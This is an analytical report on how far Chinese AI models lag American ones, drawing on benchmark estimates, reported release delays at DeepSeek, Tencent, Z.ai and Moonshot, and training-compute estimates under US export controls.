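The usual explanation is that labs train towards the tests they know, so public benchmark scores overstate what their models can do. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too short. It is probably part of the answer here. However, V4 also scored only 32% against 71% on a public collection of hacking challenges. PortBench and the hacking challenges both involve long, multi-step tasks, and Chinese models may simply be weaker at those. Either way, the public mathematics tests are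 a poor guide because all the leading models score close to 100%.

CAISI belongs to the department that writes the export controls, so its findings call for some caution, but it committed to its set of tests before it had the results. It has also reported shorter lags. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that it performs about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and about as well in cybersecurity as Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai had placed the model's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it two months behind at most, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Small choices also affect results on the public tests. The model's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends for the subject.

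Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced the widest disagreement when it came out in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, while the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reported that the gap was now a matter of weeks.

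On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 objects that 24 of the 35 test vision or agent tasks and none tests cybersecurity or demanding mathematics, where K3 turned out to be weak. The Decoder reported that K3 scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, where some American models come close to 90%. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on 41 real vulnerabilities in browser software. K3 never took full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so on about 20 of them. The British and American institutes that ran the tests had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do rather than what customers can buy.

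scaling01 put a number on the effect of test choice. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier. On a preliminary score for Epoch's index it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Both figures describe the same model in the same week. Neither is wrong, but the first is closer to everyday usefulness and the second to general ability. Moonshot itself conceded a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

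All of these figures compare public models, and the leading American labs do not always release their best ones. Anthropic's staff had access to a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic launched it in April as part of a special project and released the related Fable 5 in June. A lag measured from June therefore leaves out more than three months in which Anthropic already had Mythos Preview. American labs also do more safety testing before a release, which scaling01 thinks could hide about another month of the lag.

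How long Chinese labs will take to reach today's American frontier is harder to measure, because it requires a forecast. scaling01 extended the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai and expected them to match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, almost nine months after its April launch. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave March 2027, or 11 months. Both forecasts are longer than K3's five-month lag, so a short lag doesn't necessarily mean China has nearly caught up.

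Percentage gaps between leaderboard ratings can mislead because the rating scale has an arbitrary starting point. Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found near-parity, with Claude Opus 4.6 leading the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, by 2.7% in March 2026. The ratings work like chess ratings and come from people choosing between two models' answers. Opus had 1,503 points, so its lead was about 40 points, which on the usual scale means that people prefer its answers about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing how often people choose Opus.

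So the 2.7% is not a share of capability and can't be converted into a fixed number of months. It also depends on what people notice in short conversations, and a mathematics or hacking test would show larger differences. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record. The Stanford figure had already been 0.4% in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was new, so the two figures must come from different measures.

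Even on one index, the same gap in points can mean more or fewer months, depending on how fast the leading labs are improving. Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points between open and closed models in early 2026. By scaling01's trend lines, that is nearly seven months of progress at OpenAI's pace and under four at Anthropic's.

### The lag from 2023 to late 2026

The table lists the estimates by date. They use different methods, so a difference between neighbouring rows may come from the method. The December 2025 estimate comes from applying Epoch's rule to its published scores.

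| When | Chinese or open-weight models | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Best Chinese model, against GPT-4 | 14 | Epoch AI |
| Mid-December 2025 | Best Chinese model, against o3 or GPT-5 | about 8 on the scores of the time, about 4 on revised ones | Epoch AI, Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 | CAISI |
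| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 on Epoch's index, 1.2 to 1.6 on Artificial Analysis | scaling01 |

The lag narrowed a great deal between early 2024 and 2025. Since then it has mostly ranged from about four to eight months, with no clear trend. CAISI (2025) found in November 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American ones, and its 2026 assessments of newer models reached much the same conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute sees a modest improvement, The Decoder reported, with open models six to ten months behind at the start of 2025 and four to seven months behind by mid-2026.

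It is debatable whether K3 broke from the trend of earlier Chinese models. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, judged that it had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). But thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary score on Epoch's index, the broadest available measure, lies exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. K3 is also a very large model, so a strong result was to be expected. The evidence for a break comes mainly from coding and everyday use.

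There are fewer estimates for the rest of 2026. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a range of 3 to 12 months, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). That range is wide enough to include almost everyone's view. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said the lag could reach nine months. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If no Chinese lab had released a model stronger than K3 by early December, K3's lag on Epoch's index would have grown from about five months to between nine and ten. But a single release can erase a lag that grew this way, as happened in April.

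Proponents of the loophole view expect the gap to widen from about 2026, but no widening had appeared by July. The evidence up to then is equally consistent with the controls having failed and with their mainly limiting Chinese labs' capacity to serve models to users.

### Why a steady lag settles little

A steady lag means that Chinese and American models are improving at the same speed, but it does not show how fast the Chinese models would have improved without export controls.

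Even a perfect index of how far Chinese models are behind may not show whether the controls have delayed them. Suppose that Chinese labs start seven months behind and, with all the chips they wanted, would improve 25% faster than American labs, since it is easier to follow than to lead. They would gain three months a year and be one month behind after two years. If the controls slow them by a fifth, they improve at the American pace (1.25 × 0.8 = 1) and are still seven months behind after two years, so the controls have set them back six months. But if they would have improved at the American pace anyway and the controls do nothing, they are also seven months behind after two years.

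The lag may hold steady even when a chip shortage does real harm, because the further behind a lab is, the more it can copy from published methods and the answers of stronger models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities that Chinese labs extracted from American models. If copying speeds up whenever the gap widens, the lag will tend to settle at some level, and the controls would raise that level without making the lag grow every year. A lag of seven months might therefore have been four months without the controls, or it might still have been seven.

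Epoch's data start in January 2023, three months after the October 2022 rules, so they can't show how large the lag was before the controls. The early data are also hard to explain by chip access alone. The lag peaked in May 2024, although Chinese companies could still buy the H800 for much of the preceding year and a half, and it then narrowed while Washington was tightening the rules. Graylin and Rosenwasser interpret the narrowing as a sign that the controls had backfired. Another explanation is that most Chinese labs had only just begun, and new entrants usually close the first part of a gap quickly whatever chips they have.

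## Releases reported as late, and the causes given

A chip shortage might make a lab miss a planned release date even if it leaves the capability lag unchanged. By late November 2026, five cases had drawn most of the attention. In three, the lab had already missed its date. In the other two, people inside Tencent and Moonshot expected the next model to take longer than usual.

| Model | Planned date | Released, or now expected | Cause given | Who gave it |
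|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R2 | May 2025 | Never released under that name | Poor performance; failed training on Huawei chips | Two unnamed people, then three |
| DeepSeek V4 | Mid-February to early March 2026, according to leaks and guesses | 24 April 2026, as a preview | Months spent adapting software to Huawei chips | A social media account linked to Chinese state television |
| Z.ai GLM-5.5 | November 2026 | Year-end, or early 2027 or later | Partly, safeguards against distillation | One unnamed person |
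| Tencent's next Hunyuan | None announced | "May take longer" | Less advanced compute after the new US rule | Tencent's president, on the record |
| Moonshot Kimi K4 | About January 2027, at its usual pace | Mid-2027, if Moonshot loses all overseas compute | Loss of that compute | Unnamed people |

### DeepSeek's R2

Reuters reported early in 2025 that DeepSeek planned to release R2, R1's successor, in May. In late May the company released only an update to R1. A month later The Information, citing two unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with R2's performance and had set no new release date, according to techpartner.news' *DeepSeek R2 launch stalled as CEO baulks at progress* (2025).

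That story also mentioned a shortage of H20s, but other outlets changed the effect it was said to have. Reuters' *DeepSeek's R2 AI Model Could Create Too Much Demand for Nvidia Chips* (2025) described the shortage as a threat to R2's adoption, because most companies that would run the model used H20s. TechNode (2025) instead wrote that US restrictions on the H20 had held up R2's development, and The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed* made much the same claim. The original claim fits the dates better, because Washington began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, and a lab aiming for a May release would by then have done most of its training on chips it already had.

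In August, a Financial Times story, *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025), gave a different explanation, citing three people familiar with the matter. They said the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's after R1 came out. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on them, ran into persistent technical problems, and went back to Nvidia chips for training while keeping Huawei's for inference. The three people called these problems the main reason for the delay. Huawei had sent engineers to help, but the team could not complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. KrASIA's *DeepSeek delays R2 launch over chip woes* (2025) adds that labelling the training data took longer than expected.

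The June and August accounts are compatible, since failed runs on unfamiliar chips could easily have left Liang with a model he did not like. Nobody at DeepSeek has confirmed either account.

If the August account is right, DeepSeek had Nvidia chips to return to, so it lost time by trying a substitute, not because it lacked hardware. Whether the US controls caused that delay depends on why Beijing wanted DeepSeek to switch. Washington had just shown, with the H20, that it could cut off a chip overnight. If fear of another cutoff led Beijing to push companies towards Huawei, the controls delayed R2 indirectly. But Beijing has long wanted a national chip industry for its own reasons. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) notes that Beijing had warned Chinese AI companies against buying the H20 only days before the story came out. Washington was by then starting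 to license the chip again, so at least some of the pressure was Beijing's own choice.

It is also hard to say how late R2 was. In August 2025 DeepSeek released V3.1, which combined quick answers and R1-style reasoning in one model. The delay was about three months if V3.1 replaced R2, or eleven if V4 did.

### The wait for V4

DeepSeek never announced a planned release date for V4. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, lists three expected release windows: the Lunar New Year in mid-February 2026, late February and early March. GizChina's *DeepSeek V4 Expected to Launch in Late April with Massive Parameter Scale* (2026) counts only two missed windows. Some of these were guesses by outsiders. The best-sourced date was the week of 2 March, which people familiar with the matter gave to the Financial Times, as TechNode (2026) relayed. V4 did not appear that week, and on 10 April TechCentral.ie's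 *Waiting for DeepSeek* (2026) described it as "nowhere in sight". That same day, a Chinese outlet reported that Liang had told staff to expect the model in late April, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* (2026). DeepSeek released a preview on 24 April (Gordon, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, 2026).

V4 was therefore about nine weeks late if it was due at the Lunar New Year, about seven weeks late by the Financial Times' date, and on time by the only date anyone attributed to Liang.

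The best-known explanation comes from Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with China Central Television. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* cites the account as saying that DeepSeek could have released new versions quickly but spent months reworking its software for Huawei's Ascend chips. A state-affiliated account has an obvious reason to describe a late model as a patriotic decision, but DeepSeek's conduct is consistent with the explanation. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* (2026), DeepSeek worked with the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon to tune V4 for their hardware and did not give Nvidia or AMD the early access that chipmakers usually get.

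That tuning affects how well the finished model runs and doesn't show which chips DeepSeek trained it on. Tech Jack Solutions repeats a theory that training V4 on Ascend chips had proved difficult, but the theory comes from online discussion with no source inside the company. It is plausible, because Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported in June 2026 that Chinese chips had succeeded at inference but that training on them was still difficult.

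V4 was larger than V3 and used a new architecture, either of which could also have slowed the work. The Next Web calls the release date deliberate, about a year after R1, which would make the timing commercial. But R1 was fifteen months old by then, so the anniversary is not a convincing reason. Trivium China's *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) judged that V4 clearly trailed the leading American models and might not beat the best Chinese ones, though it credited V4's design with getting more out of limited compute. A severe chip shortage would produce a late and disappointing model, but so would a badly troubled project at a lab with plenty of chips.

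DeepSeek may be about to try training on Huawei chips again, as it did with R2. It plans to make Huawei's Ascend 950 the main hardware for training V5 in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). That report relies on several unnamed industry sources quoted in a Chinese financial daily (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Liang told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, the analysts Shan and Patel (2026) write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" elsewhere. If that is true, a delay to V5 would be easier to attribute to the controls than R2's delay was,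 because DeepSeek would have fewer Nvidia chips to fall back on.

### Tencent's next Hunyuan model

Tencent's is the only case in which a named executive publicly linked a coming model to the US rules. On the company's quarterly earnings call on 18 November 2026, an analyst asked about the rule on overseas data centres that Washington had published two days earlier. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, called it regrettable and said it had set everyone in China back. He added that training would suffer and the next version might take longer in the short term, according to *小微日活3000万*, a write-up of the call by the Chinese blogger 卫夕指北 (2026). Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports Lau's explanation that Chinese companies now had less advanced compute available, whether they rented it abroad or built it there.

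Lau gave no date for the next model, so it has no release date to miss yet. Tencent had released its latest model, Hy4, only two weeks earlier. EconoTimes reported that Tencent had said the next model "would be delayed", but Lau said nothing that definite.

There is good reason to take the statement seriously, because a listed company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. Tencent also acted on it. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said on the same call that the company was pulling out of some prepaid compute contracts because of the recent changes.

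But Tencent also had a reason to point to an outside obstacle. Its profit, on the measure it prefers, fell 6% after growing more than 10% in every quarter for a year, according to *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine Caixin. In the previous quarter, its managers had said they could resell prepaid compute at a profit of more than 30% but would not. By November they were renting more of it to outside customers, and revenue from renting out chips had grown by more than 30% in three months.

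A company short of compute for training does not usually rent out chips unless those chips are unsuitable for training. Mitchell's remarks suggest something like this at Tencent, which he said could now serve its models very effectively on a surprisingly small number of Chinese chips. Lau also expected training to suffer but serving to remain manageable. Writers who think the controls mainly limit how many users a lab can serve would have expected the opposite, at least from a company of Tencent's size.

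Tencent's next model would probably have taken longer anyway. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026) reports that, three days after the call, Tencent's Hunyuan team told users on Reddit that it wanted to make the model much bigger and was investing heavily in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. A bigger model takes longer to train on the same chips, but more chips could make up the difference. The model's size and the chip shortage are therefore partly the same cause of delay, and outsiders cannot separate their effects using what Tencent has said.

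Tencent had also complained of a shortage before the rule existed. In August 2026 Dowson Tong, who runs its cloud business, wrote in an internal company publication that a severe lack of compute across Tencent had considerably slowed model training and product development. 每经网's *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑* (2026), from the website of China's National Business Daily, reproduces the passage. Tong's is the only on-record statement in these cases about a slowdown that had already happened.

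However, Tong was answering critics who said Tencent had been slow in AI, and in the same sentence he mentioned that the company had rebuilt Hunyuan several times, which takes time regardless of chip supply. He also did not say why compute was short. Tencent's capital spending in the quarter when he wrote was more than six times what it had been a year earlier. It may have spent little the year before because it was slow to place orders, or because it could not buy the chips it wanted, as McGuire argues about Chinese companies generally.

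### GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

Nearly everything known about GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 comes from one Reuters story of 26 November 2026, which The Business Times carried. Outlets in several countries retold it within a day, so their agreement adds no confirmation. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German summary, attributes all the details to insiders.

Two people told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay. The same person said Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the new US compute rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

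The rule cannot explain the missed November date. It took effect on 19 November, and a lab still training a model then would not have released it that month anyway, since tuning and testing usually take weeks more. The rule can only explain any further delay. The most likely causes of the delay so far are the safeguards and the model's size. At roughly 3 trillion parameters, GLM-5.5 is about four times as large as the model Z.ai had been building on. A switch of hardware may also have contributed. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. This makes Z.ai less dependent on overseas rental than Moonshot, but if any of GLM-5.5's training moved there, the lab may have had the kind of trouble that DeepSeek had in 2025, though nobody has reported that it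 did.

Kimi K4 is not late. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026 and has usually put out a major model every six months, so K4 would be due around January 2027. Moonshot reportedly expects a 12-month interval only if it loses all its overseas compute, which it was working to avoid. Constantin writes that it had stepped up efforts to rent capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. Operators already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to apply for licences under the rule, so some of Moonshot's access might last until February.

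Overseas Nvidia chips were decisive in Moonshot's development of K3, according to a report in The Information cited by Cornelißen. *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary, says The Information also reported that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. A cancelled contract is better evidence of harm than an estimate of when K4 will be ready, because it has already happened and someone could check it. Sources told Reuters that compute inside China could not fill the gap.

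Distillation complicates this case as well. A person familiar with Moonshot said the American labs' safeguards had slowed the company's work and that it had begun to distil models from Google and Meta. If K4 comes out late, both the compute rule and the safeguards will have been in force for much of its development.

### How far to trust the explanations

Insiders are more reliable about dates than about causes. An employee who says a model was due in May has usually seen the plan. Explaining the delay requires judging what would have happened with more chips or better data, which an engineer working on one part of a project often can't do. The accounts of a few unnamed people are therefore reasonable grounds for accepting that R2 and GLM-5.5 missed their dates, but much weaker grounds for accepting the reasons given.

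Lau's explanation deserves the most weight, because he gave it to investors under his own name while Tencent was giving up contracts. Tong also gave his under his own name, but he was writing for colleagues and defending the company. Three people agreed that R2 failed on Huawei chips, which is decent evidence, especially as Chinese chips were still having problems with training a year later. The explanation for GLM-5.5's delay is weaker because it comes from one person. The state-linked account's explanation for V4 is weaker still, since there is no sign that it came from anyone inside DeepSeek. Online speculation hardly counts as evidence. Retellings also need care, because in covering both the H20 and Lau's remark, a later outlet presented a possible effect as an established one.

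Named and anonymous sources also tend to blame different causes. A company can openly blame American rules without admitting fault, but if it blames safeguards against distillation, it admits that it was copying. Moonshot denied in July that K3 owed its performance to distillation, so it could hardly say now that losing access to Claude had slowed it down. On-record statements will therefore tend to exaggerate the role of chips and leave out distillation, while reports about distillation will nearly always rely on anonymous sources whose interests readers cannot know.

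Many labs say nothing about delays. DeepSeek made no public statement about V4's timing, and it has reason to be wary of talking. Fortune (2026) reported that it suspended a fundraising round in July 2026, partly because Liang was frustrated that his comments to investors about competition with America had spread online. When labs stay silent, outsiders don't learn about failed training runs that have nothing to do with chips, or about shortages that labs would rather not reveal to customers or rivals. There is no way to know which goes unreported more often.

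Models that arrive on time get little coverage. On 12 August 2026 Tencent said it planned to release Hy4 soon, according to TechWeb's *腾讯Q2财报* (2026). Sixteen days later Tencent (2026) announced a preview of the model, which has 770 billion parameters. Collecting only reports of delay misses cases like this and overestimates how often Chinese models are late.

### What the intervals between releases show

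Release dates avoid some of these problems because labs announce them whether or not a model is late. The table lists the main language models that the four labs above have announced since 2023, with the number of calendar months since the lab's previous entry in brackets.

| Lab | Major releases |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM, Nov 2023; V2, May 2024 (6); V3, Dec 2024 (7); R1, Jan 2025 (1); V4 preview, Apr 2026 (15) |
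| Moonshot | Kimi, Oct 2023; k1.5, Jan 2025 (15); K2, July 2025 (6); K2.5, Jan 2026 (6); K3, July 2026 (6) |
| Z.ai | ChatGLM, Mar 2023; ChatGLM2, June 2023 (3); ChatGLM3, Oct 2023 (4); GLM-4, Jan 2024 (3); GLM-4-Plus, Aug 2024 (7); GLM-4.5, July 2025 (11); GLM-5, Feb 2026 (7) |
| Tencent | Hunyuan, Sept 2023; Hunyuan-Large, Nov 2024 (14); T1, Mar 2025 (4); HY 2.0, Dec 2025 (9); Hy3 preview, Apr 2026 (4); Hy3, July 2026 (3); Hy4 preview, Aug 2026 (1); Hy4, Nov 2026 (3) |

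The four labs did not slow down together when the rules tightened. A shared slowdown would most likely have followed the H20 restriction of April 2025, which for a few months left Chinese companies with no Nvidia AI chip they could freely import. Moonshot kept releasing at six-month intervals throughout, perhaps because it could rent chips abroad. Z.ai had a shorter interval after the one that included the restriction. Tencent and DeepSeek had gaps of nine and fifteen months that began before the restriction and lasted well beyond it. But Tencent then sped up sharply in 2026, and DeepSeek's gap also includes the Huawei experiment.

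Tencent's record shows that the pace of releases is a poor guide to whether a lab is short of chips. Tencent said in November that Hunyuan had released a major version about every two months in 2026, and its four releases from late April to 4 November were a little over two months apart. But in the middle of that run, Tong complained that a lack of compute had slowed training. 卫夕指北 dates the faster pace from February, when Tencent rebuilt the systems it trains models on. A lab that has just fixed its own methods can speed up even while short of chips, though with more chips it might have gone faster still.

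The count also depends on what a lab calls a major version. Tencent counts the preview and the finished model separately. Four months passed between one preview and the next, and also between Hy3 and Hy4. At that pace, a preview of the next generation would be due around the end of December 2026, so Lau's "longer" must mean a later date than that.

DeepSeek's fifteen-month gap between R1 and V4 would disappear under Tencent's way of counting. In that time DeepSeek released updated versions of V3 and R1, then V3.1 and V3.2, always less than five months apart. Moonshot's regular six-month interval also depends on which releases are counted. Moonshot built K2.5 by training K2 further, so the wholly new models K2 and K3 were already twelve months apart. If K4 is also wholly new and appears in July 2027, it will have taken no longer than K3 did.

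Long gaps also happen at labs that export controls don't restrict. OpenAI took 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, though it released many other models in that time. For Moonshot and Tencent, the longest gap was the first, when both were new to building large language models. The table has only 21 intervals, from four labs that number their models differently, so only a very large change in gap length would stand out from ordinary variation.

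A list of release dates can miss a delay, as it would for Z.ai in November. GLM-5.5 did not appear that month, but on 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, built on its existing model of 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times that size. If GLM-5.4 is counted as the month's major release, the list shows no delay, although the model had a quarter of the parameters Z.ai had planned for its flagship.

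## Whether training runs in China are smaller

A lab that is short of chips can shrink the model it planned or release it late, and a simple formula shows what each choice costs:

training time = compute the run needs ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data from memory or from each other. Suppose a training run needs 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the lab has 20,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 35% utilisation. Together they complete 7 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, so the run takes about 83 days. With half as many chips, it would take about 165 days.

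US rules can lengthen a run through every term in the brackets. Refused licences cut the number of chips, the 2023 speed limits left Chinese buyers with slower ones, and the H800's slower links between chips lower utilisation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) therefore assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for training on H800s, below the figure that Epoch AI normally uses. At 15%, the run on 20,000 chips takes 193 days.

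### Why labs shrink the model

If frontier training runs grow 4.2-fold a year, as McGuire estimates, halving a run puts a lab almost six months behind that trend, while waiting another 83 days to finish the full run delays that model by less than three months. But the longer run ties up the lab's chips, so the lab finishes half as many models in a year and has fewer chips for experiments. The lab also fixes the model's design at the start, so better methods that appear during the run have to wait for the next one.

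Shrinking a model also lowers its quality less than one might expect from the numbers, because each doubling of compute brings a smaller improvement than the last. A lab can later recover some of the lost quality with further training. At the end of July 2026, DeepSeek updated V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, without changing its size or architecture since April. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that further training after the main run had put the updated model well ahead of the larger V4-Pro preview on several coding and agent tests.

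The most direct evidence that a Chinese lab sizes its models to its chips comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. He told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek's compute could support only models on the order of ten billion parameters, and that larger ones would need far more compute than it could get, according to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026). He presumably meant active parameters, since DeepSeek's R1 already had several hundred billion parameters in total and activated 37 billion for each token. The remarks come from a transcript that leaked in July. An institution that invested in DeepSeek confirmed that the transcript was genuine, 李 and 温 (2026) report in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, but DeepSeek has not officially confirmed it, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026).

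Liang's other figures fit this. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the transcript, puts DeepSeek's compute at the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, the same number as in the example above. DeepSeek would therefore have to stop everything else to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 83 days. With a fifth of its chips, it could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. That is enough to train a model with about 48 billion active parameters on 35 trillion tokens, by the rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token.

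Labs choose a model's size months before release, so a shortage they foresee will mostly lead to a smaller model. If a lab loses access to chips after that choice, a delay is more likely. This may be why the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres led to forecasts of late models within days, while the earlier tightening was not followed by a slowdown in releases across labs.

### How outsiders estimate a training run

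Few labs publish their training compute, but the six-FLOP rule gives a rough total if a lab reveals a model's active parameters and the number of training tokens. Cunningham applied it to LongCat-2.0, which the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan released in 2026. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates about 48 billion on average, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total would have been about 33 times larger if every parameter had been active for every token, so a model's total parameter count is a poor guide to its training compute.

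Meituan said it used more than 50,000 Chinese chips with less memory than an H800. Cunningham estimates that a 10²⁵ FLOP training run on them would take about 33 days, assuming the chips are similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B and run at 30% utilisation, and allowing for time lost to failures. This shows that Meituan's account is plausible, but it doesn't confirm the 10²⁵ FLOP total, which the calculation assumes. Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took.

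When a lab publishes neither a model's size nor the chips used to train it, analysts sometimes estimate training compute from the model's performance. Epoch AI did this for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that adding them barely changed its overall results. The method is unreliable for individual models, though, and especially for judging whether Chinese labs use less compute, because it assumes a typical relation between compute and performance that an unusually efficient lab would not fit.

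Comparisons between single models can have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's o1 about ten times as much. Epoch acknowledges that the o1 figure is a guess. It is based on the assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, one of the models whose compute Epoch had earlier inferred from test scores.

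### The trend since 2021

Epoch AI found that training compute for the largest Chinese language and multimodal models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, against 4.8-fold for those from elsewhere. When only the largest model at each date is counted, the rates were 3.1-fold in China and 4.2-fold elsewhere. Epoch AI started from a database of 2,361 AI models as of 7 January 2025 and kept those that ranked among the ten largest in their group by training compute when they came out. It then kept only the language and multimodal models, which left 49 from China and 60 from elsewhere.

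Epoch estimates that Chinese models, whose training compute was growing 2.9-fold a year, would have needed about two years to reach the early-2025 level of non-Chinese models. That implies a gap of roughly eightfold (2.9² ≈ 8.4). A different fit to the same data gives growth of 3.5-fold a year and a lag of 18 months, which implies a gap of about 6.5-fold. Both lags are much longer than the average lag in capability, which Epoch put at seven months over nearly the same period.

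Growth in the size of Chinese training runs slowed in October 2021, a year before the first major US rules. The alternative fit puts the break in April 2021. The controls therefore cannot have started the divergence. Most Chinese companies had not yet begun to compete seriously in chatbots, and a lack of interest or money would explain their slower start.

The controls could still have affected what came later. Epoch's procedure allowed at most one bend in each line, with at least ten models on either side of it. If Chinese growth had slowed a second time in 2023, the method would have averaged the change into the 2.9-fold rate. Growth might also have sped up again after ChatGPT if Chinese labs had been free to buy chips, and we can't tell that from a single line through the data either.

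Epoch also warns that its coverage of Chinese models may be worse, because its staff find it harder to discover models through Chinese-language documents. The Chinese trend counts only the largest models, so it would look too slow if Epoch had missed one of them. ByteDance's proprietary models are an obvious place to look for omissions.

The snapshot predates R1 and all later models. In April 2026 Epoch found that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models had grown, "though not dramatically so". The comparison is loose because the best models are not always those trained with the most compute. Epoch thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size, and guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro was too.

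### The largest Chinese runs of 2026

For most of the two years before mid-2026, open-weight models stayed at around one trillion parameters. Labs improved them with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning instead of larger training runs, according to Moonshot's account as summarised in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. That changed in July with Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) calls the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Within days, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion.

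K3 is less of an outlier in compute. Moonshot divided most of K3's parameters into 896 blocks called experts and routes each token through 16 of them, so the model activates only about 104 billion parameters per token. 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* notes that the company did not disclose its chips, training tokens or GPU-hours. Cunningham assumed that Moonshot used as much text as Meituan did and estimated 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the main training run. The plain six-FLOP rule gives slightly less, 2.2 × 10²⁵. The total would double if Moonshot trained on twice as much text, so the estimate could be off by a factor of two or so.

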